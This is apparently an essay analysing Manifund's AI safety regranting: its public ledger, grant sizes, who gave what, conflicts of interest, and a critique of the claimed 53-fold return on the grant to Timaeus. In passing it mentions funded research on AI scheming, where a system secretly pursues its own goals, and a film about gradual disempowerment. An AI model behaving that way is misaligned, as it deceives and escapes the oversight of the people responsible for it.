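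Much of the evidence for the first two benefits comes from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. It received its first research funding from Manifund regrantors in 2023 and later raised $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson quotes its director, Jesse Hoogland, as "pretty sure" that the public grant played a significant role in securing later money. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have raised that money anyway, but perhaps not as soon.

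Hubinger's public support for Timaeus also led two other regrantors, Ryan Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, to add money. This saved them time, since Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and knew the work well. But a later funder who saw three names on the page could easily mistake them for three independent judgments.

In another case, publication had a smaller effect than Manifund later suggested. In 2024 Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to write a survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors gave $9,000. Chen then mentioned the project on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2026 Manifund wrote that this had led Coefficient Giving "to fund the rest." But according to Richardson's earlier account, a grantmaker there saw the post and added $5,000, while other donors gave $12,000. Coefficient Giving declined to fund the polished version for policymakers that Leech had also proposed.

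Publishing reasons can help even funders who would never have contributed to the same project, because they can see what others have already covered. Applicants can also see what kinds of work regrantors want. Most funders explain their decisions privately, if at all. One applicant, Brian Wang, who proposed developing new antiviral drugs, called an open discussion with Becker "a breath of fresh air."

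Regrantors don't always give their reasons, though. For the eight projects that received the most from the 2025 program, Manifund's ledger lists 25 contributions from regrantors and quotes an explanation for 19. One of the six without an explanation was for $30,000. Some of those regrantors may have explained themselves elsewhere on the site, but a funder relying on the ledger would not see their reasons.

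The record also covers the start of a grant much better than the end. Manifund admitted in its review of 2023 that, as far as it could tell, regrantors and grantees had little contact after the grant was paid. A donor judging a regrantor can read why they expected a project to succeed, but may have to find out independently whether it did.

This may be partly why track records attracted little money in the first year. Manifund had hoped that good grants would encourage others to add to regrantors' budgets. About 40 individuals gave $95,000 to projects through the site in 2023, but very little to regrantors' budgets. Perhaps it was too early, since most regrantors had been making grants for only a few months. But people who like browsing public proposals may also prefer to choose for themselves, in which case publishing everything would attract donors but not money for regranting.

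Donors get more privacy than grantees. D is still anonymous, and Manifund's 2025 announcement named the regrantors but not their donors. Donors can choose which regrantors to support, so they can influence which projects receive money. Outsiders can check whether a regrantor is connected to a grantee, but they can't check this for an unnamed donor.

### Objections to publishing everything

When the program launched, a former grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund commented that some information on the site, such as one applicant's medical expenses, should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen disagreed, but admitted to being "idiosyncratic" about this. In an ideal world, Chen wrote, "almost no information would be kept private," except for things like instructions for making bombs. Chen credited this attitude with much of the success of Manifold Markets and wasn't very worried about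 its downsides at Manifund, because applicants who disliked it had plenty of other funders to choose from. Chen still gave a 30% chance that feedback from grantees, regrantors and donors would lead Manifund to change its policy within a year.

Another commenter pointed out that an applicant with an almost unique name loses much more privacy than one called John Smith, whose application an employer or landlord would probably never find by searching. The commenter thought this loss of privacy would needlessly discourage some good applicants, and that Manifund could make pages harder to find through search engines while keeping them open to everyone in the field.

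This seems right, and Manifund would give up little by doing it. Other funders and regrantors could still read the reasons, while a stranger searching for the applicant's name would be less likely to find them. The people who most need privacy are also among those regranting is meant to reach. Someone thinking of leaving a job might not want to announce it before the money has arrived, and anyone can see when an applicant gets no support. At least 96 of the 150 proposals posted in 2023 had received no grant by the end of the year.

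Chen's argument that applicants could go elsewhere was stronger in 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was still making more than 100 grants a year. Three years later, Manifund's policy has not changed. The grantmaking.ai team, with Manifund's help, compromised by letting applicants keep sensitive details private.

### Gao's microgrants and the Falcon Fund

In 2026 Manifund began handling several kinds of giving that differed from the original program. One started when Leo Gao, an AI researcher, asked Chen for help with the logistics of making very small grants and launched the program the same day. Every grant is $10,000. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* lists the scope as mostly AI alignment, plus anything else that interests Gao, with no application deadline. Gao wanted unusual and ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and had no patience for the usual language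 of academic grant applications. Manifund reported that Gao had made ten grants by the summer.

A fixed amount saves time because nobody has to negotiate a budget. It suits a researcher who needs a month or two to try something, but someone who needs $30,000 would have to find the rest elsewhere. Manifund treats the program as a pilot for employees of AI companies who pay for part of their own regranting budgets.

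The Falcon Fund, which Abramovitch has led since April, supports animal welfare, particularly work on how advanced AI will affect animals. Abramovitch thinks both AI safety funders and animal welfare funders mostly ignore this subject. Abramovitch makes all the decisions, aims to do so within a week and takes no salary. Manifund charges 5% to handle the payments. Although it is called a fund, it is a simple case of regranting, in which donors give money to one person because they trust that person's choices.

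The fund hoped to raise $2 million by May 15. Raising money seems to have been harder than expected, since Chen reopened the fund's page with a lower minimum. On September 29 the fund renewed a call for proposals worth $500,000. By then, according to Manifund, it had given $140,000 to five projects. That is an average of $28,000 each, near the bottom of the $25,000 to $150,000 range in which the fund says it mainly makes grants.

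### Loans and investments

Manifund also encourages regrantors to lend to or invest in companies, particularly for amounts of $100,000 or more. Few donors could do this from an ordinary donor-advised fund. Manifund had tried it on a small scale in 2023, when Chen and another regrantor invested $40,000 in Lantern Bioworks, a company developing bacteria that might prevent tooth decay.

The largest recent examples come from JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Zhang invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and lent $400,000 to Ink & Switch. If a company repays a loan or an investor buys the company, the proceeds normally go back to the regrantor's Manifund account for further grants. Regrantors can't keep the profit, but they could increase their grant budgets by choosing profitable companies, whether or not those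 companies make AI safer.

Manifund also suggests paying for specific results. In one case, a donor agreed to buy three long essays from the magazine The New Critic for $10,000. The donor knows in advance what the money will buy, which is rarely true of a research grant.

### Whose money is it?

Self-funded regrantors must have at least $50,000 to give in 2026. Manifund provides them with fiscal sponsorship, shows them proposals they might not have seen, and invites them to its Discord server, dinners and meetups.

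Self-funded regrantors are donors using a payment service, however well they know the field, because nobody has delegated a decision to them. In its review of 2023, Manifund wondered whether it could persuade large donors to keep $1 million to $10 million a year in accounts there, as they would at a donor-advised fund. Self-funded regranting looks like a version of that plan. It may be a very good service, especially for an employee of an AI company who wants to support a former colleague without dealing with the paperwork. But its success would not be evidence for or against donors trusting other people to choose grants for them.

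Manifund picks its ordinary regrantors partly for their judgment, while a self-funded regrantor mainly needs money. Manifund would especially like to hear from people with contacts it lacks. A self-funded donor who makes poor choices can continue until their money runs out, while a regrantor who does so with someone else's budget might not get another.

The answer changes when a regrantor pays for only part of the budget. If an employee of an AI company puts in $50,000 and another donor adds $50,000, the donor's half is ordinary regranting. The donor might also be reassured that the regrantor's own charitable money is at risk, provided that both halves go to the same projects. But a regrantor could save their own money for favorite projects and use the donor's for everything else.

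Zhang's fund is harder to classify. Zhang decides how to spend money pooled from several donors, but those donors chose Zhang directly, and the fund pays only some of its grants through Manifund.

Self-funded regrantors can still add to the public record, because published reasons are just as useful to other funders whoever supplied the money, but they make Manifund's totals a poor guide to the size of its regranting program. People donated $7.05 million through the site in 2026 up to November 1. Zhang's fund accounted for $2.77 million of its grants, and the grantmaking.ai round probably added another $1 million. The regrantors in Manifund's own program gave only about $840,000 in the first half of the year. Excluding Zhang's fund and grantmaking.ai, donations were running at about the same monthly rate as in 2025.

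## Where Manifund's regrantors sent $2 million in 2025–26

Manifund lists the grants made by regrantors in its own program in a public ledger, so they are easier to follow than its self-funded donors. A copy from July 6, 2026 shows 331 grants to 201 projects since 2023, worth $5.1 million. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 of those grants to 88 projects, for a total of about $1.98 million. The ledger rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, so the totals below may be off by a few thousand.

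### Small grants, large recipients

The median grant was about $6,500 and the mean about $13,600.

| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 82 | $257,000 | $3,100 |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 58 | $1,081,000 | $18,600 |
| Over $50,000 | 6 | $645,000 | $107,500 |

Only one grant in 15 was for $50,000 or more, compared with about a third of the FTX Future Fund's regrants. Few large funders would handle such small sums. According to Manifund, Longview rarely considers grants of less than $200,000, which would rule out all but one of the 146 grants. Ryan Kidd spent $600 to help someone present a poster in Tokyo and $502 on a researcher's trip from China to a conference.

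About $330,000, or a sixth of the money, went to projects that explain AI to the public, including a feature film, a journalism program, a TikTok channel and a musical. A few small grants had no obvious connection to AI, such as $400 for a campaign against killing male chicks and $5,000 for work on organ donation.

Regrantors often fund the same project more than once, so the sizes of individual grants understate how concentrated the funding is. Joel Becker, for example, gave about $72,000 in four payments to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI. Of the 88 projects, 49 received between $5,000 and $50,000 in total, the range Manifund gave when it announced the 2025 regrantors. Another 31 received less. The remaining eight received $1.11 million, or 56% of the money. One of these, the research group Forethought, got $365,000 from five regrantors. The 68 projects outside the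 top 20 shared about $450,000.

### Who gave the money

| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | Forethought, $200,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | Lyptus Research, $150,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 | Luthien and Inspect Evals, $20,000 each |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | A feature film, $97,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | Apart Research, $100,000 |
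| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | Forethought, $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | Forethought and Lightcone, $50,000 each |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | Two research projects, $40,000 each |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | Lightcone, $50,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | Research on hazardous knowledge in AI models, $24,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | Three projects, $10,000 each |
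| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | Lightcone, $25,000 |
| Nuño Sempere | 2 | $100 | Two projects, $50 each |
| Isaak Freeman | 1 | $100 | A sleep experiment, $100 |

Kidd and Chen made nearly half of the grants but gave only 15% of the money. Without their grants, the median grant would have been $10,000. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Becker, who works at METR, together gave 40% of the money.

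Some of this difference arose because Manifund raised only some regrantors' budgets. Becker started the cycle with $100,000 and received four increases, for a total of $350,000 by April 2026. Hobbhahn, Larsen and Mangla each received $100,000 and no increase from Manifund during the cycle.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* puts the pool at 13 regrantors. The ledger lists 14, but two of them gave only $100 each, so the other 12 made nearly all the significant decisions. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund first announced for 2025 are not in the ledger.

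### Seed money and top-ups

Manifund presents regranting as a way to seed early-stage projects. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson looked for new projects that needed money quickly and that Open Philanthropy might miss. In a note to the post, Chen compared good regrants to angel investments, the first outside money a startup gets. To Chen, less suitable ones felt "more like post-Series A top-ups," or extra money for organizations that already had plenty of backers.

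The table below classifies the 20 largest recipients in the 2025 cycle. A recipient counts as established if it already had substantial funding or a body of finished work when the regrantors paid it. Some of these classifications are judgment calls.

| Project | Amount | Regrantors | When funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Established |
| Lyptus Research, bridge funding | $150,000 | 1 | New |
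| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Established |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Established |
| Film about gradual disempowerment | $100,000 | 2 | New |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Established |
| Research on acausal interactions | $80,000 | 3 | New |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | New |
| Philanthropic advising | $50,000 | 1 | Unclear |
| Inspect Evals | $50,000 | 3 | Established |
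| Cyberattack evaluations | $41,000 | 1 | New |
| Transluce | $40,000 | 4 | Established |
| Standalone world-models | $40,000 | 1 | New |
| General career support | $38,000 | 1 | New |
| Career transition into AI safety | $32,000 | 1 | New |
| CaML, on AI and animals | $30,000 | 2 | New |
| Isolating hazardous knowledge in AI models | $29,000 | 3 | New |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $28,000 | 3 | Established |
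| PIBBSS | $25,000 | 1 | Established |
| Progress Studies YouTube channel | $20,000 | 1 | New |

Eleven of the 20 largest projects were new, eight were established and one was unclear. But the established projects received more money, about $855,000 compared with $630,000 for the new ones. Even if all 68 smaller projects were new, established ones would have received 43% of the cycle's money.

This result depends heavily on not counting Forethought as a new project. The group, whose founders include the philosopher Will MacAskill, was only about a year old. But on its fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, it reported raising $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, far more than the $1 million above which Manifund is less keen on funding an organization. Longview and Coefficient Giving had also both evaluated it and recommended it to donors. If recipients were classified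 by age, Forethought would count as new, and new projects would have about two thirds of the top 20's money.

Lightcone had also passed that mark. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes two grants totaling $2.96 million. The regrantors gave Forethought and Lightcone a combined $500,000, a quarter of their total giving.

Other established groups were short of money. Apart Research had been building its program for two and a half years and had 22 peer-reviewed publications, but its funding was due to end in June 2025. Ngo gave it $100,000 that month. PIBBSS, which supports exploratory AI safety research, had already received $25,000 from Kidd, who explained the choice in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Leech gave PIBBSS another $25,000 in December 2025.

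Lyptus Research fits Manifund's description much better. Its founder, Sean Peters, had been a software engineer for 12 years. Becker gave Peters $32,000 to move into AI safety, then $41,000 for research on AI and cyberattacks. The resulting study extended METR's method for measuring AI abilities to offensive hacking, using ten security professionals for comparison. By April 2026 Peters had overspent the grants and had two colleagues to pay. In *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus Research asked for enough to keep going for two months. Becker thought Peters kept asking for too little, and gave $150,000.

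The ledger lists the three Lyptus projects separately, so the top 20 contains 18 recipients. Peters's work received $223,000, more than a third of what the new projects in the table got. Becker could judge it unusually well because it built directly on research by METR, Becker's employer. Regranting is supposed to use this kind of private knowledge, but Becker was also paying for work that makes METR's method more influential.

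Another new project will need far more than seed money. Salaba's *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment* asked for $100,000 to $200,000 for a script prototype, a test video and a production plan for a film about people slowly handing control of society to AI. Making the film would cost an estimated $2 million, and promoting and distributing it another $3 million to $5 million. If nobody provides that money, the regrantors will have paid only for the preparatory work.

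There is a good argument for some of the top-ups, since a donor might reasonably want to fund good work that the largest funder can't support. Larsen gave to Lightcone partly because it cannot get money from many of the usual sources, and Mangla gave a similar reason. Nanda wrote that Open Philanthropy endorsed Forethought but could not fund it directly. But Lightcone was already well known in the field, so a donor could have given to it without a regrantor's help.

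Some regrantors also seem to have chosen well-known organizations because they had money left. Hobbhahn wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but gave about half of a remaining budget to Lightcone. Hobbhahn thought institutional donors should be paying for Lightcone's event venue, and said much the same about Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models. Nanda said that having found no better use for the money was a minor reason for the grant to Forethought. If regrantors with $100,000 or more start running out of little-known projects to fund, larger budgets may mostly lead to larger top-up grants for well-known organizations.

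### Several backers

Twelve of the 20 largest projects had more than one regrantor, compared with 13 of the 68 smaller ones. Richardson treated multiple backers as a good sign because it meant several experts thought a proposal was worth funding.

Backing from several regrantors is a better sign that a project is good if they decided independently. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each regrantor would back 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If one regrantor backs a project, there is a 75% chance it is good. If three back it independently, the chance is 96%, but if the second and third copy the first, it is still 75%.

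Abramovitch's support for Tarbell was partly a response to Hobbhahn's and partly a separate judgment. Abramovitch wrote that Hobbhahn's earlier recommendation was "a great sign," but also talked to Tarbell's director for an hour and a half and worried that the center was growing too fast. Hobbhahn had different evidence, since several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him and he had found them unusually careful.

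Regrantors can also agree because they know the same people. Larsen and Mangla both work at the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. They were two of Lightcone's four backers and two of the three funders of research on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot communicate affect one another's choices by predicting them. They may have reached their views separately, but a donor should probably give their agreement less weight than that of two unconnected regrantors.

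Sometimes a project needs several backers because it is expensive. Becker told Lyptus that there was no more money in the budget and suggested that other funders consider it. In other cases the second backer adds little, as with the film, where Leech gave 97% of the regrantors' money and Chen gave the rest.

The ledger doesn't show which explanation is right, because it lists the month of each grant but not who offered first or what the regrantors had read. In March 2026, for example, Perez, Nanda, Mangla and Kidd each gave $10,000 to Transluce, an AI research organization. They might have agreed on the amount, followed one another or each picked a convenient round number.

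The ledger also lists only the people who funded a project. For example, it shows that three regrantors gave a total of about $11,000 to a TikTok channel about AI safety, but not that Abramovitch refused. Abramovitch argued in the comments that $100,000 a year was too much for reposting short clips and that cheaper workers could achieve four or five times as much for the money.

So far the regrantors' public support has not attracted much other money on Manifund's site. For seven of the eight largest projects, regrantors supplied about 98% of the money raised there. The exception, Lightcone, raised around $100,000 from others. Some recipients may have used the endorsements to raise money elsewhere.

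### What the reasons are worth

Nanda's explanation for giving $200,000 to Forethought is one of the most informative. It covers the group's influence on AI companies, its funding gap and why an interpretability researcher should fund strategy research. Nanda wrote, "I have not personally engaged much with Forethought's work," and relied mainly on the opinions of respected colleagues. Nanda also did not think the money was critical to the group's survival. Readers might conclude that the grant added little, but they could not judge this without Nanda's disclosures.

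Forethought now quotes part of the comment to other donors. In the excerpt, Nanda says he thinks the group does great work and is happy to support it. The excerpt is labeled as part of a longer comment, but donors who read only the excerpt will miss the caveats.

Perez explained a $100,000 grant to the same group in two sentences, saying that Forethought had raised research areas Perez and some collaborators had not considered. Perez's explanation was much shorter than Nanda's, but it was based on direct experience of the work, which Nanda's was not.

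Hobbhahn planned to spend less than five minutes on each grant and wrote of one $3,000 grant, "I have not vetted the project in detail." So little vetting seems acceptable for such a small amount, especially as Hobbhahn sometimes paid in stages. One software developer received $10,000 for a month's work and another $10,000 after it went well.

Several regrantors disclosed conflicts of interest. Abramovitch, who gave $20,000 to CaML, disclosed being on its board and having helped write the proposal. Kidd, who had no such role, gave it another $10,000. Mangla wrote that the AI Futures Project was working with Lightcone, and that this had probably influenced a $50,000 grant. Readers can use these disclosures to discount a regrantor's opinion, but they can't tell from them whether the regrantor would have made the same choice without the connection. Mangla's profile has no written reason for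 three other grants, which made up the other half of the budget.

### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger doesn't include refused proposals, so readers can't tell from it how selective a regrantor is. A regrantor who funded five of the six projects they considered would look the same as one who funded five of 60. The ledger also doesn't show how much applicants asked for or which projects regrantors found themselves.

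The ledger also doesn't record how long decisions took. Its dates can be misleading, because the money may move long after the regrantor has decided. Hobbhahn and Abramovitch seem to have written their recommendations for Tarbell in the autumn of 2025, judging by the order of comments on their profiles, but the ledger dates both grants to June 2026. Tarbell itself may have caused the delay, but it would still be useful to know how often such delays happen.

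A few grants are missing from the ledger, which is supposed to contain every regrant. Nanda's profile lists $1,500 for a 2025 workshop on interpretability, and Abramovitch's lists $5,000 for a study of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety media. These missing amounts are too small to change the totals much.

The ledger's largest gap is what happened to the money afterward. Some grantees report back, but their reports are on the individual project pages. For Lyptus Research's grant, the ledger lists only a date, a name and "$41K." Lyptus's *What this grant produced* gives a rough breakdown of costs, links the money to the published hacking study and notes that a second line of research produced no finished work.

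## The 2023 grant to Timaeus and other evidence on results

Most of the evidence on what regrants achieved comes from grants that Manifund has chosen to write about. The research group Timaeus comes first in both Manifund's 2025 review and its 2026 appeal. Manifund calculates that the early grant to Timaeus has been worth more than all the money Manifund's regrantors have ever given away.

### From a six-month project to a $160 million grant

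In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of research. They suspected that the structures inside a neural network form during training in sudden jumps called phase transitions, and hoped that detecting these jumps would help people understand what a finished model is doing. The mathematics came from singular learning theory, which few people had applied to AI safety.

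Four regrantors gave $143,200 that August. Most of it came from Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, and the rest from Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Richardson thought this was regranting at its best, because it let donors benefit from Hubinger's private knowledge of Hoogland's work. When Timaeus launched in October, it named Hubinger as one of its two advisers, so the best-informed funder also had the closest ties to the project.

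| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 |
| From mid-2024 | Second appeal on Manifund | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | About $3.5 million |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | Up to $160 million |

The autumn money was $426,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round and $29,400 through Lightspeed. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) dates about $1.56 million of Coefficient's money to January 2025. The table leaves out some smaller grants, including money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

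In its second appeal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 and got 12% of it, although it now had both published research and well-known supporters.

In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with automated research to find stronger reasons to trust advanced AI. Resolution's other founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In July it announced a $160 million commitment, roughly four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

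### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the donations as if they had bought shares in a startup:

- Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
- Divide by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return.
- Multiply the regrantors' $143,000 by 53, which values their stake at $7.6 million.

Manifund had regranted about $5.2 million in total, so on this reckoning Timaeus alone more than paid for the program.

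The result depends heavily on the 20% credited to Timaeus. Manifund thought about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but chose a lower figure in case Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, deserved most of the credit. Resolution lists seven founders, four of them from Timaeus, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as supporting "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving." The regrantors supplied 24% of the 2023 money, so they get 24% of whatever is credited to Timaeus. For their share to reach $5.2 million, Timaeus needs credit for about $22 million, or 14% of the grant. Manifund's 20% is a reasonable guess, but so is 10%, which would leave the program below $5.2 million.

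According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. If only the guaranteed money is counted, the stake is worth about $5.15 million, almost exactly what Manifund has regranted.

The calculation also ignores dilution. When a startup raises money, it issues new shares, and earlier investors own a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year. If this was 20%, the 2023 donors would have paid $599,700 for a fifth of a $3 million organization, and the regrantors would have owned 4.8%. If $32 million buys another fifth in 2026, Timaeus's part of Resolution is worth $160 million, and 4.8% of that is $7.6 million. But the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each have cut the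 regrantors' holding by a fifth, leaving them with 2.4%, worth about $3.9 million.

If the company sold a fraction *f* of its shares in each round, the stake would be worth $7.6 million × (1 − *f*)³. That would cover the $5.2 million if *f* was below about 12%, but startups often sell more than that in a round.

| Credit given to Timaeus | Manifund's method | With 20% sold each year | With 20% sold and only the guaranteed grant |
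|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.0M | $1.3M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $3.9M | $2.6M |
| 50% | $19.1M | $9.8M | $6.6M |

Someone who gives Timaeus half the credit can therefore accept both corrections and still conclude that the stake covers the program. If they give it only 20%, either correction alone reverses the conclusion.

Some of the 53-fold increase probably also reflects the growth of AI safety funding as a whole. That funding grew enormously over these three years, and Coefficient made most of its largest grants for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026 alone. Any group that was still operating and ready to expand would probably have received more money.

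By the same calculation, the $455,400 that Timaeus received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed would now be worth $24 million, more than the $21.3 million the two funders expected to give out between them that season. Manifund still did better relative to its budget, because it had put about 7.5% of its 2023 money into Timaeus, compared with their 2%. But a donor could have shared in this success through a fund with a panel of evaluators and an annual budget many times larger than Manifund's.

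### What the money measures

The $160 million is the expected cost of Resolution's plans, which include 40 to 80 staff within two years and a lot of computing. A company's investors pay for a share of future profits, so the price they accept is evidence of what they think the company is worth. A grant's size depends much more on the cost of the work. If Hoogland's team had solved an important problem for $143,000 and disbanded, the return by Manifund's method would have been zero.

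Whether the money reduces the risk from AI is a separate question. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail."

Timaeus's findings so far are encouraging but mixed. The 2023 grant was meant to show whether the research was worth continuing, and both Timaeus and Richardson think it did. Richardson wrote that the main idea about phase transitions seemed to have been validated. Timaeus was more careful in 2024, reporting sharp transitions in very simple models but more gradual stages in larger ones. It had also developed a way to estimate how much a network's internal settings can change before its behavior does, and expected other safety researchers to use the method widely.

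The second project shows how hard it is to trace results back to a grant. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on the project's four planned studies. Timaeus never did one of them. Another was supposed to produce a detector for hidden behaviors, which Timaeus never built, though someone else completed a similar project. A third led to a paper on how models generalize and to ongoing research. The fourth contributed to a paper funded by the AI Security Institute. Timaeus had received only a fraction of the money it wanted, and changing plans is normal in research. But a donor trying to work out what the $80,680 bought would have to divide the credit for several papers among several funders.

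Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR.AI and advised Timaeus informally, was impressed by how quickly the group had built a strong team. He had not evaluated the research in depth and was somewhat skeptical of it because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain less than people hoped.

### What would have happened without the grant

The proposal contains the best evidence on this. Hoogland's team had no other funding yet but had already applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for somewhat broader projects, and both later approved the applications.

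Other people had noticed this research too. The same team had run a summit on singular learning theory, and a Speculator gave its organizers $20,000. Lightspeed's first batch of grants included $31,900 for an entry called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability," presumably for Liam Carroll, a collaborator who later joined Timaeus. Austin Chen recalled that regrantors had played a "game of chicken" over Timaeus because everyone thought it was obviously good and nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. If Timaeus was that obviously good, Hubinger's private knowledge may have mattered less than Richardson thought.

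If Richardson was right that Timaeus would probably have raised the later money anyway, the regrants gave the team several extra months and a bit more financial security.

Manifund and Hoogland may be right that the regrantors' public support helped Timaeus get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that would make the fund's grant weaker evidence that Hubinger had chosen well. If the fund's evaluators gave partly because Hubinger had, their grant was not an independent judgment of his choice. If they reached their own conclusion, they would probably have given without the regrant, so Manifund can't take full credit for attracting their money.

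Manifund replies that a few months can matter a lot. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that starting a safety project three months earlier is "really valuable." But the forecast is about the gap between companies, and an early start in 2023 still helps years later only if the project keeps its lead.

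If the regrants brought forward only the original six-month project, the gain after three months was roughly half of that project, or $70,000 worth of research. If they also brought forward everything Timaeus did afterward by three months, the gain would be larger. At Timaeus's 2025 level of funding, assuming the $3.5 million was for one year, three months of work cost nearly $900,000. That is about six times the original grant, which would be an excellent result but much less than 53 times. The three-month lead could also have disappeared if Timaeus had to wait for something else, such as the merger or better AI tools.

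### Can a few successes carry the program?

Manifund's other reply is that giving depends on rare successes, so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." This is a serious argument, because one very good grant can make up for a hundred that achieve nothing, and Manifund compares Timaeus's value with the total it has regranted, which includes the ordinary and disappointing grants.

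However, the comparison with venture capital fails when other funders would have supported the same project. An early investor in a successful company makes money even if others would have bought the same shares. But a donor who wants to make a difference gains very little from a success that other funders would have paid for at almost the same time, because the grant did little to cause it.

Manifund also picked its examples with hindsight. For its 2026 appeal, it had Anthropic's Claude rank its past regrants by how well they had turned out, then listed the top five and the eighth. The ledger on Manifund covers 201 projects, so the list is weak evidence about the typical one. Some project was bound to end up with the largest AI safety grant, and its first funders were bound to look farsighted. Suppose 500 small projects were looking for money in 2023. Regrantors who picked 54 of them at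 random would have had an 11% chance of funding the one that later received the largest grant. Finding it is therefore some evidence of skill, but luck remains a plausible explanation.

### The other successes

Most of the other successful projects had money from elsewhere too:

| Project | Regrants | Other money around that time | Later funders or investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long, who later founded Eleos AI | $7,200 | About $4,800 from other donors on Manifund | Macroscopic, Longview |
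| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | $25,000 from another funder | Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | An individual donor, then Lightspeed | Not listed |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Support from the Center for AI Safety | Not listed |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Subscriptions and the founder's consulting | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving |
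| Apollo Research | $335,000 | About $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Investors, in a round Manifund puts at about $20 million |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, is probably the strongest case. It was running part-time on $35,000 a year before the regrants, which were its first outside funding. Joel Becker thought other philanthropists were "scared to touch China," both for political reasons and because they knew too little about it. The money let ChinaTalk's founder spend less time on paid consulting. Its audience roughly doubled to 51,000 subscribers by 2025, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. It now has five full-time staff. Subscriptions might eventually have paid for this growth, but there is no sign that another funder was about to step in.

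Becker was much less sure about Long's grant than Manifund's retelling suggests. Long, in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, asked for five weeks' salary. Becker estimated that media work and job hunting would take about 100 hours of that time, rounded this up to 120 and paid $60 an hour so that Long could spend those hours on research instead. Becker doubted that Long needed the money and expected the grant to change only part of what Long did. The two had briefly been housemates, which is how Becker heard about the opportunity. Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" and reported finishing a paper on whether AI models' statements about themselves could help show if they have moral status. That paper was already under way and led to further research. Eleos, which Long founded a year later, has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of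 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It is hard to credit much of that to the 120 hours Becker funded.

Neuronpedia is a good example of a success that nobody could have foreseen. In 2023 it was a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a language model responded to. Chen gave $2,500 for work its developer, Johnny Lin, had already done, mainly because the website was so well made, and admitted having little idea whether it would help with AI safety. Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* shows that another funder approved $25,000 for Lin at about the same time. By February 2024 all of this money was gone, and Lin was paying the bills personally until the Long-Term Future Fund provided funding. By then Lin had dropped the game and turned the site into a research tool, which DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Chen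 considers it "one of my most prescient grants." It was a good bet on Lin, but larger grants from other funders kept the project going.

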